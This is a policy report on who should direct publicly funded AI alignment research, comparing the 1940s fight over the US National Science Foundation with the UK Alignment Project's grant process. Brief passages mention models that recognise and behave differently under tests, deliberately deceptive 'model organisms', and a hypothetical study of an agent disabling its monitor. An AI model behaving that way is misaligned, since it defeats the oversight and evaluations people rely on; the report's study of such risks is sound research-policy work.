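# Who should direct publicly funded AI alignment research: scientists, agencies or legislators

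## What a public alignment fund has to decide

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and remain under human oversight as they become more capable. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), employ teams that do it, as do some universities and nonprofit groups. Governments have begun to pay for it too, so someone has to decide how much public money to spend, on which questions and on whose projects. The United States fought over the same decisions for science as a whole between 1942 and 1950. The engineer Vannevar Bush wanted scientists to govern federal research money, while Senator Harley Kilgore and President Harry Truman wanted elected officials to be accountable for it.

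### Alignment research and two of its questions

Frontier labs shape a model's behavior partly by having people or other models rate its answers, then adjusting it to favor answers that score well. This method works less well when the rater cannot fully understand the model's work, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) explain in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, and the problem grows as models become more capable. The Alignment Project, an international grant fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, describes today's methods as "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow".

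Definitions of alignment differ over whose intentions count. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, even if the developer intended something bad. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* uses a wider definition that covers human intent in general, avoiding harmful side effects and staying under human control. Public funders have reason to prefer the wider definition because they spend the money of people who are neither developers nor customers.

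Public money now supports research on how to measure failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million requests. A tester who tries 100,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce the failure about a hundred times daily. Simply running more tests is a poor remedy, because ruling out a rate of one in ten million with 95 percent confidence takes some thirty million independent trials without a single failure. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta received $165,000 for a year to work on this problem, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Jiang plans to borrow statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events, which Amii (2026), the institute where Jiang is a fellow, describes as underused in AI.

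Another question is whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has a two-year UK grant for five researchers to study this "test awareness", build tools to measure it and find ways to counteract it. The two questions are connected because even thirty million clean trials provide little evidence about a model that can recognize a trial.

### Why a government might pay when labs already do

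The economic case for public funding rests on the idea of a public good, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) roughly characterizes as a desirable good that private companies are likely to undersupply. If a lab pays for a general method of detecting deception in AI models and publishes it, rivals can use it for free, and most of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people who are not the lab's customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that primary research has large upfront costs and concludes that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research. That is an inference from how research markets usually behave, and the paper also proposes a different remedy, compulsory insurance, under which insurers or labs would in effect pay jointly for safety research. The benefits also cross borders, so a country that pays for alignment research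 alone is paying partly for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks to climate, nuclear safety and global health for lessons.

However, much alignment work has commercial value, because a model that does what its developer wants is a better product. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public bodies to look for work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, since money spent on other work might only replace what companies would have spent anyway. They also warn that alignment work can backfire by speeding up capabilities more than safeguards, or by making a system just safe enough for a company to release but still too dangerous for society.

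AI companies work on alignment, but they leave gaps within the field. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback, and 24 percent were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal machinery is doing. They found one paper on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them, and none on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other. They expected companies to gain little further incentive to work on either topic, or on systems with safety designed in from the start. The count omits unpublished work and is more than two years old, so it is better evidence about incentives than about what labs do today. *Real-World Gaps in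 AI Governance Research* (2025), a larger comparison of company and university papers, found that corporate research was concentrating increasingly on alignment and pre-release testing.

Some of those gaps may be widening in long-term research. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by a Google DeepMind team a year earlier. Both teams may well be right about where they can do the most good. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues for paying outsiders to do the rest. It says that labs are well placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing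 power but have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, and that someone should pursue ideas that would matter if today's dominant methods fail.

Independence from AI companies is another reason for public funding. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic for an outside evaluator, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". A company may also prefer not to investigate some questions, such as whether its product passed a safety test only because it recognized the test, or whether the features that keep users coming back are addictive. Labs do publish unwelcome findings. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. But the company decides which of these questions its staff pursue, and an outside funder can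 pay for research on the ones it neglects.

Researchers who aren't paid by AI companies can still be biased. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), a university professor, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to years of "motivated reasoning" about the dangers of AI work. Philanthropy, the obvious alternative to state funding, is also tied to the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies' share listings, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the main donors have much of their wealth in AI. Tax money depends less directly on the labs' share prices, but labs can influence a public fund in other ways and may even capture it, so that it serves the industry instead of the public.

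### Five decisions and four claimants

Directing a research fund means making any of five decisions: how large the fund is, what its priorities are, which projects it supports, when a project stops, and how to judge the results. People who argue over who should "control" research money are often talking about different decisions.

The first decision is how much to spend. In the US, Congress first authorizes a program and sets a spending ceiling, then appropriates the money, though a program can have either without the other. In Britain, ministers put the figure in the budget. In October 2026 the government said it would invest an additional £120 million in AISI (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News). No accepted formula gives the right amount. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked which areas would improve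 substantially with $10 million over two years. At the other extreme, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use.

A fund's priorities are the questions it invites people to answer. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* lists two: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Under these it lists many narrower problems. Whoever writes such a list decides much of what the fund will and won't consider before anyone applies.

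This report discusses three ways of choosing projects. In peer review, other researchers in the field judge the proposals, usually through scores and a panel discussion. Alternatively, an agency official called a program manager (sometimes "programme director" in the UK) defines a research program, chooses its projects and can end them. Legislators can also use an earmark, which is money they assign to a named recipient or project without a competition.

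Stopping a project can be dramatic or routine. The Canadian grant to Jiang lasts one year with a possible second, so it ends unless someone decides to continue it. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a tighter arrangement for another program, the Challenge Fund, which pays researchers monthly in arrears and only after they report on milestones. Finally, evaluation can cover one grant or the whole fund, and it shapes the next round of funding decisions.

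Four groups claim a right to make these choices. Scientists base their claim on knowledge, which lets them tell promising ideas from hopeless ones. Agency officials can point to their responsibility for a public purpose and their view of many projects. Their claim is most natural in a mission agency, a government body that funds research for a set purpose such as defense, health or energy, however it chooses projects. Legislators approve the money and must answer to the taxpayers who provided it. Appointees of a president or minister carry out an elected government's program and can give orders to the agencies under them.

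*Expert Survey* recommends that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) consider "directly appropriating funding toward the most promising research areas". This combines two decisions: whether to appropriate money and which research areas are most promising. Only Congress can make the first, but it can settle the second in detail in the appropriation or leave it entirely to the agency.

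### One grant, from the budget to the final report

Suppose a statistician at a public university in Ohio wants $600,000 over three years to estimate how often an AI agent will switch off the software that monitors it. Congress has authorized an alignment program of up to $50 million a year at a federal science agency and appropriated $30 million for the first year. Legislators have set the total, with no input from the statistician beyond perhaps a letter to a senator.

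The head of the agency, a presidential appointee, asks for an emphasis on cybersecurity. Career staff hold two workshops with researchers and then write a call for proposals with four topics, one of which is rare failures. By this point the appointee, the staff and the researchers have all influenced the priorities.

An agency receives forty proposals on an alignment topic and has money for eight. Two reviewers rate a statistician's project in Ohio excellent, but a third, who works at a frontier lab, thinks it is naive about how companies deploy AI agents. The panel ranks it ninth. The agency official then notices that the sixth-ranked proposal repeats work the agency already supports, and funds the statistician's project instead. The scientists' ranking strongly influences which projects get funded, but the official makes the final decision.

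Eighteen months later, the lab retires the model the project was using, and the statistician misses a milestone. The official allows six more months. Then a new president appoints a new agency head, who orders a review of every grant in the program and cancels several, but not this one. The final report estimates that the agent disables its monitor once in four million tasks. A committee of outside scientists finds the method sound. Auditors who work for Congress find that no lab has adopted it, and the appropriations committees read the auditors' report before setting the next total.

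Small changes in the rules would have given these decisions to other people. Ohio's senator could have used an earmark to name the university in the spending bill, and there would have been no panel. A strong program manager might also have worked without a panel, and could have sought out the statistician, set the milestones personally and ended the project at month eighteen.

### Why the choice is harder for alignment

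Everything in that story could happen to a grant in chemistry. Three features of alignment make it more awkward to say who should decide.

Alignment research has no agreed measure of success. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68 percent of the safety tests it surveyed rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model, unlike the way people use AI systems where safety matters most, and that the idea of "safety" behind such tests remains under-specified. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the target itself, human values, is fundamentally underspecified, but grants that alignment research yields insight into how models fail. Success is easier to measure in some parts of the field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) worked on ten specific failures that public benchmarks or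 automated audits can measure, but it describes its tests as "only proxies" for misalignment in real use. If a fund's evaluators insist on numbers, they risk favoring questions that can already be measured.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many of them work for frontier labs or used to. For its human comparison group, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* recruited 28 people with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure, but cautioned that researchers at frontier labs, with more resources and time, might have done better. Public bodies also recruit from these labs, and the Alignment Project advertises that AISI's technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fund has to decide whether to let people with such ties judge work that may embarrass an employer or help a competitor, or to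 exclude them and lose their first-hand knowledge of the newest models.

Time may also be short. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said at the launch of the Alignment Project that progress was "not happening fast enough", as Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The timing of safety research could matter as much as the amount. In Gan's economic model, safety knowledge lowers every later hazard, so knowledge gained early protects more. If development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, extra safety research weighted toward the early months cuts that to 51 percent; a 25 percent chance falls to 14. These starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model covers a lab's computing power rather than grants. But its dangerous period lasts only 18 months at full speed, which is shorter than the grant for the test-awareness work in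 Tübingen. If that is roughly right, a fund that takes a year to choose its projects has used up most of the time in which they could help. Hurrying has its own risk, because if the estimate is badly wrong and the hard problems take decades, it would underfund the slow theoretical work that labs have least reason to pay for.

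## The fight over control of the National Science Foundation, 1942 to 1950

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US agency that funds basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in view, across most of the sciences. The first bills to create it in peacetime reached Congress in July 1945, and President Truman signed the last one in May 1950. In the official history *The National Science Foundation*, Mazuzan (1994) finds that nobody in those five years seriously questioned whether the government should support science. The dispute was over how to support it, and above all over who would control the agency.

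### What each side learned from the war

In June 1941 the Roosevelt administration created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Vannevar Bush, to bring civilian scientists into military and medical research. By the end of the war it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on 2,300 contracts with 321 companies and 142 universities and nonprofit bodies, according to *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins 2020). The work led to the use of radar in combat, the production of penicillin and the atomic bomb.

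Bush attributed OSRD's success largely to its independence. Congress funded it directly, and no department with other responsibilities could tell it what to study. Bush wanted to keep both conditions in peacetime, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science*.

Senator Harley Kilgore thought OSRD drew on too narrow a group. A small-town lawyer from West Virginia and an ally of organized labor, he admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science, according to the Wilson Quarterly. But he had served on Truman's Senate committee investigating the defense program and thought the country was wasting much of its talent. OSRD's four largest contractors were MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia. The American Association of Scientific Workers complained that the office had overlooked many chemists, biologists, clinicians and earth scientists. Bush answered that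 secrecy and time pressure had limited the choice.

Kilgore's first bill, in August 1942, would have drafted every scientist, technician and laboratory not already doing war work. A second version in 1943 proposed an office directly under the president with power to requisition laboratories and open up patents. The American Association for the Advancement of Science called this regimentation, and Bush sent Kilgore a 12-page letter objecting that the bill treated science as a tool of military preparedness. Neither bill left committee. By early 1945 Kilgore had given up conscription and was circulating a draft for a "National Science Foundation" that would work through grants and contracts.

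An attempt to let scientists outside the government run military research had already failed. In November 1944 the secretaries of war and the navy asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the government, to set up a Research Board for National Security. Harold Smith, the budget director, warned Roosevelt that the board "would not be responsible to any part of the Government", and in March 1945 Roosevelt barred the services from funding it. In June, two years before the veto, Truman and Bush took the positions they would later defend. Truman upheld the ban, writing that control of military research must stay "solely within the framework of the government". Bush told Truman that the conflict-of-interest laws could make it practically impossible for a government office to use unpaid scientists in peacetime.

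### Two designs for a peacetime agency

In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush how the government should support science after the war. *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* (Mills, 2021) reports that Bush had suggested the request, hoping to get ahead of Kilgore. Bush answered with *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023) and arranged for Senator Warren Magnuson to introduce a matching bill on July 19, 1945. Kilgore reportedly felt "double-crossed" and introduced a rival bill the following Monday.

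After joint hearings with 100 witnesses, Kilgore and Magnuson agreed on a compromise bill, S. 1850, in February 1946. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) contains the bill's text and the case for it. The bill is the most fully worked out version of Kilgore's plan, although he had softened several points to win support.

| Disputed point | Bush's report, 1945 | Kilgore's compromise bill, 1946 |
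|---|---|---|
| Director | The board appoints | The president appoints, with Senate consent, after hearing the board |
| Board | Nine part-time private citizens, whom the president selects, govern the agency | Nine part-time presidential appointees, plus the chairs of the scientific committees, advise it |
| Type of research | Basic research, medicine and long-range military research | The same, plus engineering, with at least 15 percent of research money each for health and defense |
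| Patents | The government normally gets a free license for its own use | Results of fully funded work are ordinarily free to everyone |
| Geography | No formula | The states share at least 25 percent of non-defense research money |
| Social science | No division for it | A division of its own, with limited support at first |

The last of the five principles in Bush's report made the foundation responsible to the president and Congress, with the usual audits and budgets. But a new president might have needed three years to appoint a majority of its nine members, because they would serve four-year terms and as few as two seats might open each year. Below them, committees of scientists would draw up the programs, recommend who should receive money and review the quality of the results. Bush thought ordinary departments could not do this well because they are "under constant pressure to produce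 in a tangible way".

Kilgore at first wanted a board with members from labor, industry, agriculture, small business and education (Mills, 2026, *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?*). S. 1850 dropped that form of representation and instead included measures to make scientific advice hard to ignore. It would have given the board its own paid secretary, full access to the agency's information and the right to publish its disagreements with the administrator. Kilgore's subcommittee expected the full-time officials and part-time scientists to act as "a continual check" on each other.

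By 1946, Bush and Kilgore differed less over basic and applied research than later summaries suggest. In a 2021 article, Mills writes that Bush wanted the agency to fund basic science and Kilgore wanted it to fund applied research, which fits Kilgore's early bills. But in 1946 Kilgore's subcommittee called support for the basic sciences "the primary need". It estimated that about 70 percent of university research money went to basic work, compared with 15 percent of the government's and 5 percent of industry's.

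Kilgore's subcommittee recommended that Congress approve a separate budget for each division and, except in unusual circumstances, leave the choice of projects to the agency's scientific staff. Bush proposed almost the same thing, so he and Kilgore disagreed mainly about who would set priorities and who could dismiss the person in charge.

Geography was the exception, because Kilgore wanted Congress to fix part of the distribution by law. A quarter of the non-defense research budget would go to the states, two-fifths of it in equal shares and the rest in proportion to population. On a budget of $40 million, the states would have divided $10 million. Each of the 48 states, along with Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, would have received about $78,000 before the population share. Only tax-supported and land-grant colleges could spend this money, which left out private universities such as Harvard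 and Columbia. Bush wanted the best scientists to get the money wherever they worked.

The patent dispute was about who should profit from research that taxpayers had paid for. Bush feared that universities and companies would stay away if they had to surrender their inventions, and he wanted the foundation to decide hard cases itself. Under S. 1850, a contractor that had put substantial money of its own into an invention could keep a fair part of the commercial rights, but the public could freely use whatever the government had fully financed. Kilgore's subcommittee insisted that the bill left existing patent law alone. A House committee later described it as making "extensive changes in the patent laws", according to the *Legislative History of the National Science Foundation Act of 1950*. Both descriptions are defensible, since the bill would have left privately financed inventions alone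 but changed the terms of research contracts across the whole government.

### Scientists divide over the director

Scientists were divided over Bush's plan. Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences, opposed any foundation because he feared federal control of universities. Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, organized a committee to support Bush's report. The chemist Harold Urey and the astronomer Harlow Shapley formed another committee to seek a compromise. It had more than two hundred members, including Einstein, Fermi and Oppenheimer.

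The Senate passed S. 1850 by 48 votes to 16 in July 1946, after removing its provision for social science. The bill died in the House, where Bush had endorsed a rival measure close to the original Magnuson bill. By then many scientists worried about how much research the armed forces were funding. Representatives of almost seventy scientific societies formed a joint committee in February 1947 and voted on how to run the foundation. Of the committee's members, 63 percent favored a director appointed by the president, and 18 percent wanted a large board that would choose the director. Another 18 percent preferred a small board like the one Congress had just created for atomic energy.

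This is decent evidence that many organized scientists would accept presidential appointment, but weaker evidence that they preferred it on principle. Truman had made clear that he would insist on it, and the committee wanted a bill that could pass.

Senator Alexander Smith, a New Jersey Republican, sponsored the next serious attempt, S. 526. The Senate amended it to have the president appoint the director and to spread some of the money geographically, then passed it 79 to 8. House and Senate negotiators removed both amendments. Congress sent Truman the bill that summer even though his budget officials had already told congressional committees what he would accept.

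### Truman's veto and the case for a board

Truman refused to sign S. 526 on August 6, 1947. His memorandum on the bill (Truman Library, 1947) begins with the administrative structure it would have created. The foundation's twenty-four part-time members would have to meet only once a year. They would elect nine of themselves to an executive committee, which would have to meet only six times a year and would normally appoint the director. More than seventy other part-time officials would sit on special commissions and on divisional committees, which would have real powers.

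Truman's main objection was constitutional. The president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, but he would have had no effective way to hold the members responsible, and "two layers of part time boards" would have separated him from the director. The director would also have chaired a committee coordinating research across the government, a job Truman thought belonged to the president. He thought the bill gave control over national policy and large sums of public money to people who were "essentially private citizens", and showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes".

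Truman also objected to the members' conflict of interest. The bill's qualifications for membership ensured that most members would work for institutions eligible for the grants they awarded. He argued that this would "inevitably give rise to suspicions of favoritism" however honest the members were, which was unfair both to them and to universities that deserved an impartial hearing. He proposed that full-time officials make the decisions and part-time scientists advise them.

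Bush's report had only partly addressed this problem. It asked Congress to relax the conflict-of-interest laws so that members could keep their outside jobs, as long as they took no pay from a profit-making institution that received money from their part of the foundation. The rule didn't cover universities, so a dean could have served as a member even if his university held several contracts from that part of the foundation.

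Mills's 2026 article collects several answers that the bill's supporters gave in the wider debate. Smith argued that devotion to knowledge drives scientists, whoever pays them. Senator Robert Taft, the leading conservative Republican, thought a director appointed by the president would face "all kinds of political pressure". James Conant, the president of Harvard, conceded that human nature would make it difficult to spend the money wisely, but he thought a board more likely to be impartial than a single administrator, because a board "is hard to get at and harder still to push around". He admitted that the structure was unusual in government, but said the idea of federal grants for fundamental research was unusual too.

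Conant's argument is the best of these, but it addresses a different worry from Truman's. A board with many members may well resist a senator or president who wants a favor. That does little good if most of its members share an interest in sending money to universities. Smith's claim about scientists' motives would meet the objection if it were true, but Bush doubted it. In 1953 he privately told a colleague that it would be "fatal" if the public came to see federal support as a subsidy for universities. Truman said little about what would happen if a president misused the power of appointment.

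Truman could also veto the bill without interrupting research funding. It provided no new money, only permission for the foundation to receive transfers from other agencies, and those agencies could go on paying for research themselves.

### The settlement of 1950

In 1948 some members of Congress and Truman's advisers worked out a compromise. The Senate passed it by voice vote, but it never reached the House floor. A revised version became law on May 10, 1950.

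Under the *National Science Foundation Act of 1950*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, but must first give the National Science Board a chance to make recommendations. The director serves for six years "unless sooner removed by the President" and sits on the board without a vote. The president also appoints the board's twenty-four other members, with Senate consent, for staggered six-year terms. They must be eminent in science, medicine, engineering, agriculture, education or public affairs, and Congress asked the president to consider nominations from scientific and educational bodies.

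In return, the board got real power over the director. It set the foundation's policies, and the director could not take final action on any scholarship, research contract or grant until the board had reviewed and approved it "in each instance". The board could delegate some of its work to an executive committee, but not policymaking or these approvals, except for minor changes to contracts it had already approved. Taft accepted presidential appointment of the director because the board had this control over spending. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said the Act had "satisfactorily met" his objections.

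The 1950 act met Truman's constitutional objection but left most of the conflict of interest in place, because people from universities could still sit on a board that approved grants to universities. Congress did bar the director from holding a post at a grantee without the board's approval, and it kept some criminal conflict-of-interest laws in force for board members in matters that directly involved the foundation. But Physics Today's *National Science Foundation* (1950) reported that Truman's first appointees were scientists, educators and industrialists, and Mazuzan describes the early board as dominated by academic scientists and administrators. Truman had objected to such people deciding on grants, and they still did, though now the president had chosen them and the Senate had confirmed them.

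Congress settled the other disputes with vague language. The Act required the foundation to "avoid undue concentration" of research but set no quota for the states. The foundation could consider where fellowship candidates lived only when they were about equally able. Each contract had to protect both the public interest and the contractor's fair claims to an invention, which left patents to negotiation, much as Bush wanted. The foundation could fund "other sciences" besides those the Act listed, and its officials could decide whether that included social science. The U.S. Code now names the social sciences among the fields from which board members may come. Bush also succeeded in making basic research the agency's main purpose, with military work only at the request of the secretary of defense.

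In 1968 Congress shifted some power from the board to the director. An amendment let the director take most final actions without the board's approval in each case, according to a note in the U.S. Code, but the board kept its power to establish policy. The 1950 Act stated that the president could remove the director but did not include a rule for removing board members. This omission became important when President Trump dismissed the whole board in April 2026.

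### What the delay cost

While Congress disagreed over the foundation, other agencies took on research funding. On August 1, 1946, Truman signed both the law creating the Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Act. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb project's facilities the following January and became a major sponsor of physics. As OSRD wound down, Bush himself transferred 42 medical contracts to the Public Health Service, whose National Institute of Health built a popular grant program.

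By 1949–50 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 percent of a federal research and development budget of about $1 billion, according to Blevins. NSF started with $225,000 to set up its offices. For its first full year it asked for close to its legal limit of $15 million and got $3.5 million. That was about a tenth of what Bush had proposed for a first year. Its first director, Alan Waterman, never opened the medical division that the Act required, because the National Institutes of Health already dominated medical research.

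The foundation also lost its chance to coordinate federal science, which both Bush and Kilgore had wanted it to do. The Act directed it to evaluate other agencies' research, and the president's budget office pressed it to do so. Waterman declined because he thought a small, new agency would only make enemies by evaluating the programs of larger ones. Mills's 2021 article quotes the historian Daniel Kevles's conclusion that NSF became "only a puny partner" in a system with many sponsors.

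The delay was only one cause of this. Kilgore's bill had left atomic energy to separate legislation, so Congress would probably have created an Atomic Energy Commission anyway. Young scientists in the Navy had been planning a research office since the war and expected it to work alongside a civilian foundation. The Korean War made Congress reluctant to spend money on a new civilian agency in 1951. The clearest loss from the delay was medicine, which Bush's plan had assigned to the foundation but another agency took over while Congress argued.

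The Navy's office was also a better patron than many scientists had feared. A naval officer ran it, with a civilian as deputy, yet it paid for much unclassified basic research that had little to do with ships. University scientists could propose their own projects and publish the results, and eminent scientists helped to evaluate the work. Waterman had been its chief scientist, and NSF copied many of its methods. These terms probably mattered more to researchers from day to day than who had appointed the director. But a mission agency can change them. In 1967 the Defense Department published a report that judged "undirected research" not very cost-effective.

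Congress could settle such a dispute quickly when it felt it had to, as it did over atomic energy. A bill of October 1945, based on a draft by Bush and two colleagues, would have let nine part-time commissioners choose a full-time administrator. Thousands of scientists from the bomb project campaigned against it, mainly because of its secrecy rules and the role it allowed the military. Ten months later Truman signed a different bill, with five full-time commissioners appointed by the president and a committee of scientists to advise them. This was close to the structure Truman wanted for NSF, but the argument over NSF continued for almost four more years.

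### Where the comparison with alignment holds and where it fails

The same conflict of interest would arise in alignment research, and would probably be worse. NSF's board could draw on every science, as well as farming, education and public affairs, so a physicist would often be voting on money for botanists. Because alignment experts are scarce, many members of an alignment fund's board would have worked with the applicants or would hope to apply themselves. Conant's argument for a board that is hard to pressure also applies. An alignment fund may support research that embarrasses a large company or the government of the day, and a single official whom the president can dismiss is easier to pressure than twenty-four people with fixed terms.

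The comparison fails on the question of who holds the instruments of research. Companies had excellent laboratories in 1945, and OSRD relied on them, but no private company held the main research instruments of the day. Kilgore's subcommittee estimated that the federal government paid for about $700 million of the more than $800 million the country spent on research in 1944. The government also controlled the atomic plants. Bush and Kilgore could therefore assume that whoever controlled the federal money would largely control what scientists could do.

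A public alignment fund cannot assume that money and freedom are enough for scientists to do their research. Industry now far outspends the government on research and development in the US, and frontier labs own the most capable models and decide who may examine their inner workings. A fund could give a professor five years of secure money and complete freedom, as Vannevar Bush wanted, but a company might still prevent the experiment by refusing access to its model. Changing who appoints the fund's director would not help. Studies of the newest systems would face this problem, though much theoretical work and experiments on models that anyone can download would not.

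The patent dispute looks different for the same reason. Kilgore wanted to attach a condition to public money, which could work because universities and many contractors needed the money. A frontier lab may not need a grant at all. The public's problem is also more about getting access to models it hasn't paid for than about using inventions it has. A fund that wants this access will need something besides grants to bargain with, or a law that requires labs to provide it.

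Truman's idea of a conflict of interest is also too narrow for alignment. He worried about members whose employers might receive grants. A frontier lab could take no public money and still have a strong interest in which questions a fund chose to study, since the answers might delay a product or lead to regulation. Bush's proposed rule, which applied only to members whose companies received money from the foundation, would let that lab's employees take part.

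Alignment also has a definite purpose, which weakens the case for leaving priorities entirely to scientists. Bush argued for the greatest freedom in basic research, where nobody can predict what will prove useful, but he put representatives of the War and Navy Departments on the committee in charge of military research. By the same reasoning, an alignment fund might give officials a say over work on urgent failures in current models and leave long-range theory to researchers.

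The most worrying difference is time. Congress took almost five years to settle NSF's structure, more than three times as long as the dangerous period in Gan's model. Truman could veto a flawed bill knowing that the Navy and other public agencies would keep paying for science. If a government spends years arguing over who should run an alignment fund, frontier labs will do much of the work in the meantime, on questions they choose.

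## How public alignment money is directed today

Agency staff make most decisions about public alignment grants. Legislators approve budgets for whole departments, outside scientists mainly advise, and private partners add money to some funds. The UK's Alignment Project is the best-documented example, because AISI published the competition's rules beforehand and its figures afterwards.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

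The fund grew while the competition was running. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, foundations and companies. By February 2026 new partners had raised that to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. British ministers could decide how much Britain contributed, but 44 percent of the final sum came from pledges that were not in the original total.

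Partners could also attach conditions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute offered up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research, through the research organization CIFAR (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. They also listed up to five relevant earlier works. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million.

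Each proposal had to pass five criteria:

- **Relevance:** it addresses the fund's objectives, and preferably its published research priorities.
- **Feasibility:** the team can carry out the plan with the time and money requested.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to what already exists.
- **Actionability:** it has tangible outputs and a route by which somebody will use them.
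- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise and track record to deliver.

The criteria of feasibility and actionability could count against slow theoretical work. AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and the awards partly support this. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could shape the behavior of AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on making the results of AI training more predictable.

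UK AISI reported that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It did not give the exact number of applications, so the first and last success rates below are upper limits.

| Stage | Proposals considered | Proposals that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | More than 800 | 101 | Under 13 percent |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59 percent |
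| Whole competition | More than 800 | 60 | Under 7.5 percent |

Under the rules in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI specialists called "research sponsors" first reviewed the quality of eligible applications. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with an assigned sponsor for three or four weeks on the proposal's scope, methods, risks and budget.

At that point the sponsor had to step aside, to avoid what AISI called "advocacy bias". A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications and made recommendations, and a Selection Board made the final decisions. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so the companies among them may have had a say in the choice.

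The independent panel had less influence than its place in the procedure suggests. AISI's staff made about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections at the first stage, before the panel saw any proposals. More than half of the proposals they shortlisted were funded. Applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback.

The timetable also left little time for that first stage. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later. At full length, 800 expressions of interest would contain close to a million words. Staff could start reading early submissions before the deadline, and a quick read is enough to reject many weak proposals. But a quick read is a less reliable way to judge an unfamiliar idea from someone outside the field, and AISI said it wanted such people to apply.

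One benefit of the speed was that the winners were publicly announced on February 20, 2026, less than seven months after the launch. Even so, that was more than a third of the 18-month dangerous period in Gan's model, and most of the research had not yet begun.

Truman's objection to NSF's proposed board applies in a milder form to the fund's advisory board. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is designing an AI system meant to be safe from the start. Another member runs Redwood Research, and a third works at Google DeepMind.

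None of this shows favoritism. LawZero's project fits the fund's priorities well, the published procedure gives the advisory board no role in choosing projects, and AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward. But such ties create suspicion anyway, as Truman warned. Publishing who sat on the panel and the Selection Board, and who withdrew from which decisions, would remove much of that suspicion.

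The fund received applications from 42 countries and chose projects from eight, a distribution Kilgore might have asked about. Without data on the number and quality of applications from each country, nobody can tell whether the reviewers favored familiar places or the strongest proposals came from a few countries. The fund set no geographic quotas apart from conditions such as Canada's.

### What happens after an award

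Like AISI's Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against agreed milestones. This lets officials stop paying a failing project within weeks, but the host institution has to cover salaries first. A new nonprofit may struggle to do that, though a large university can do it easily. AISI allowed one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

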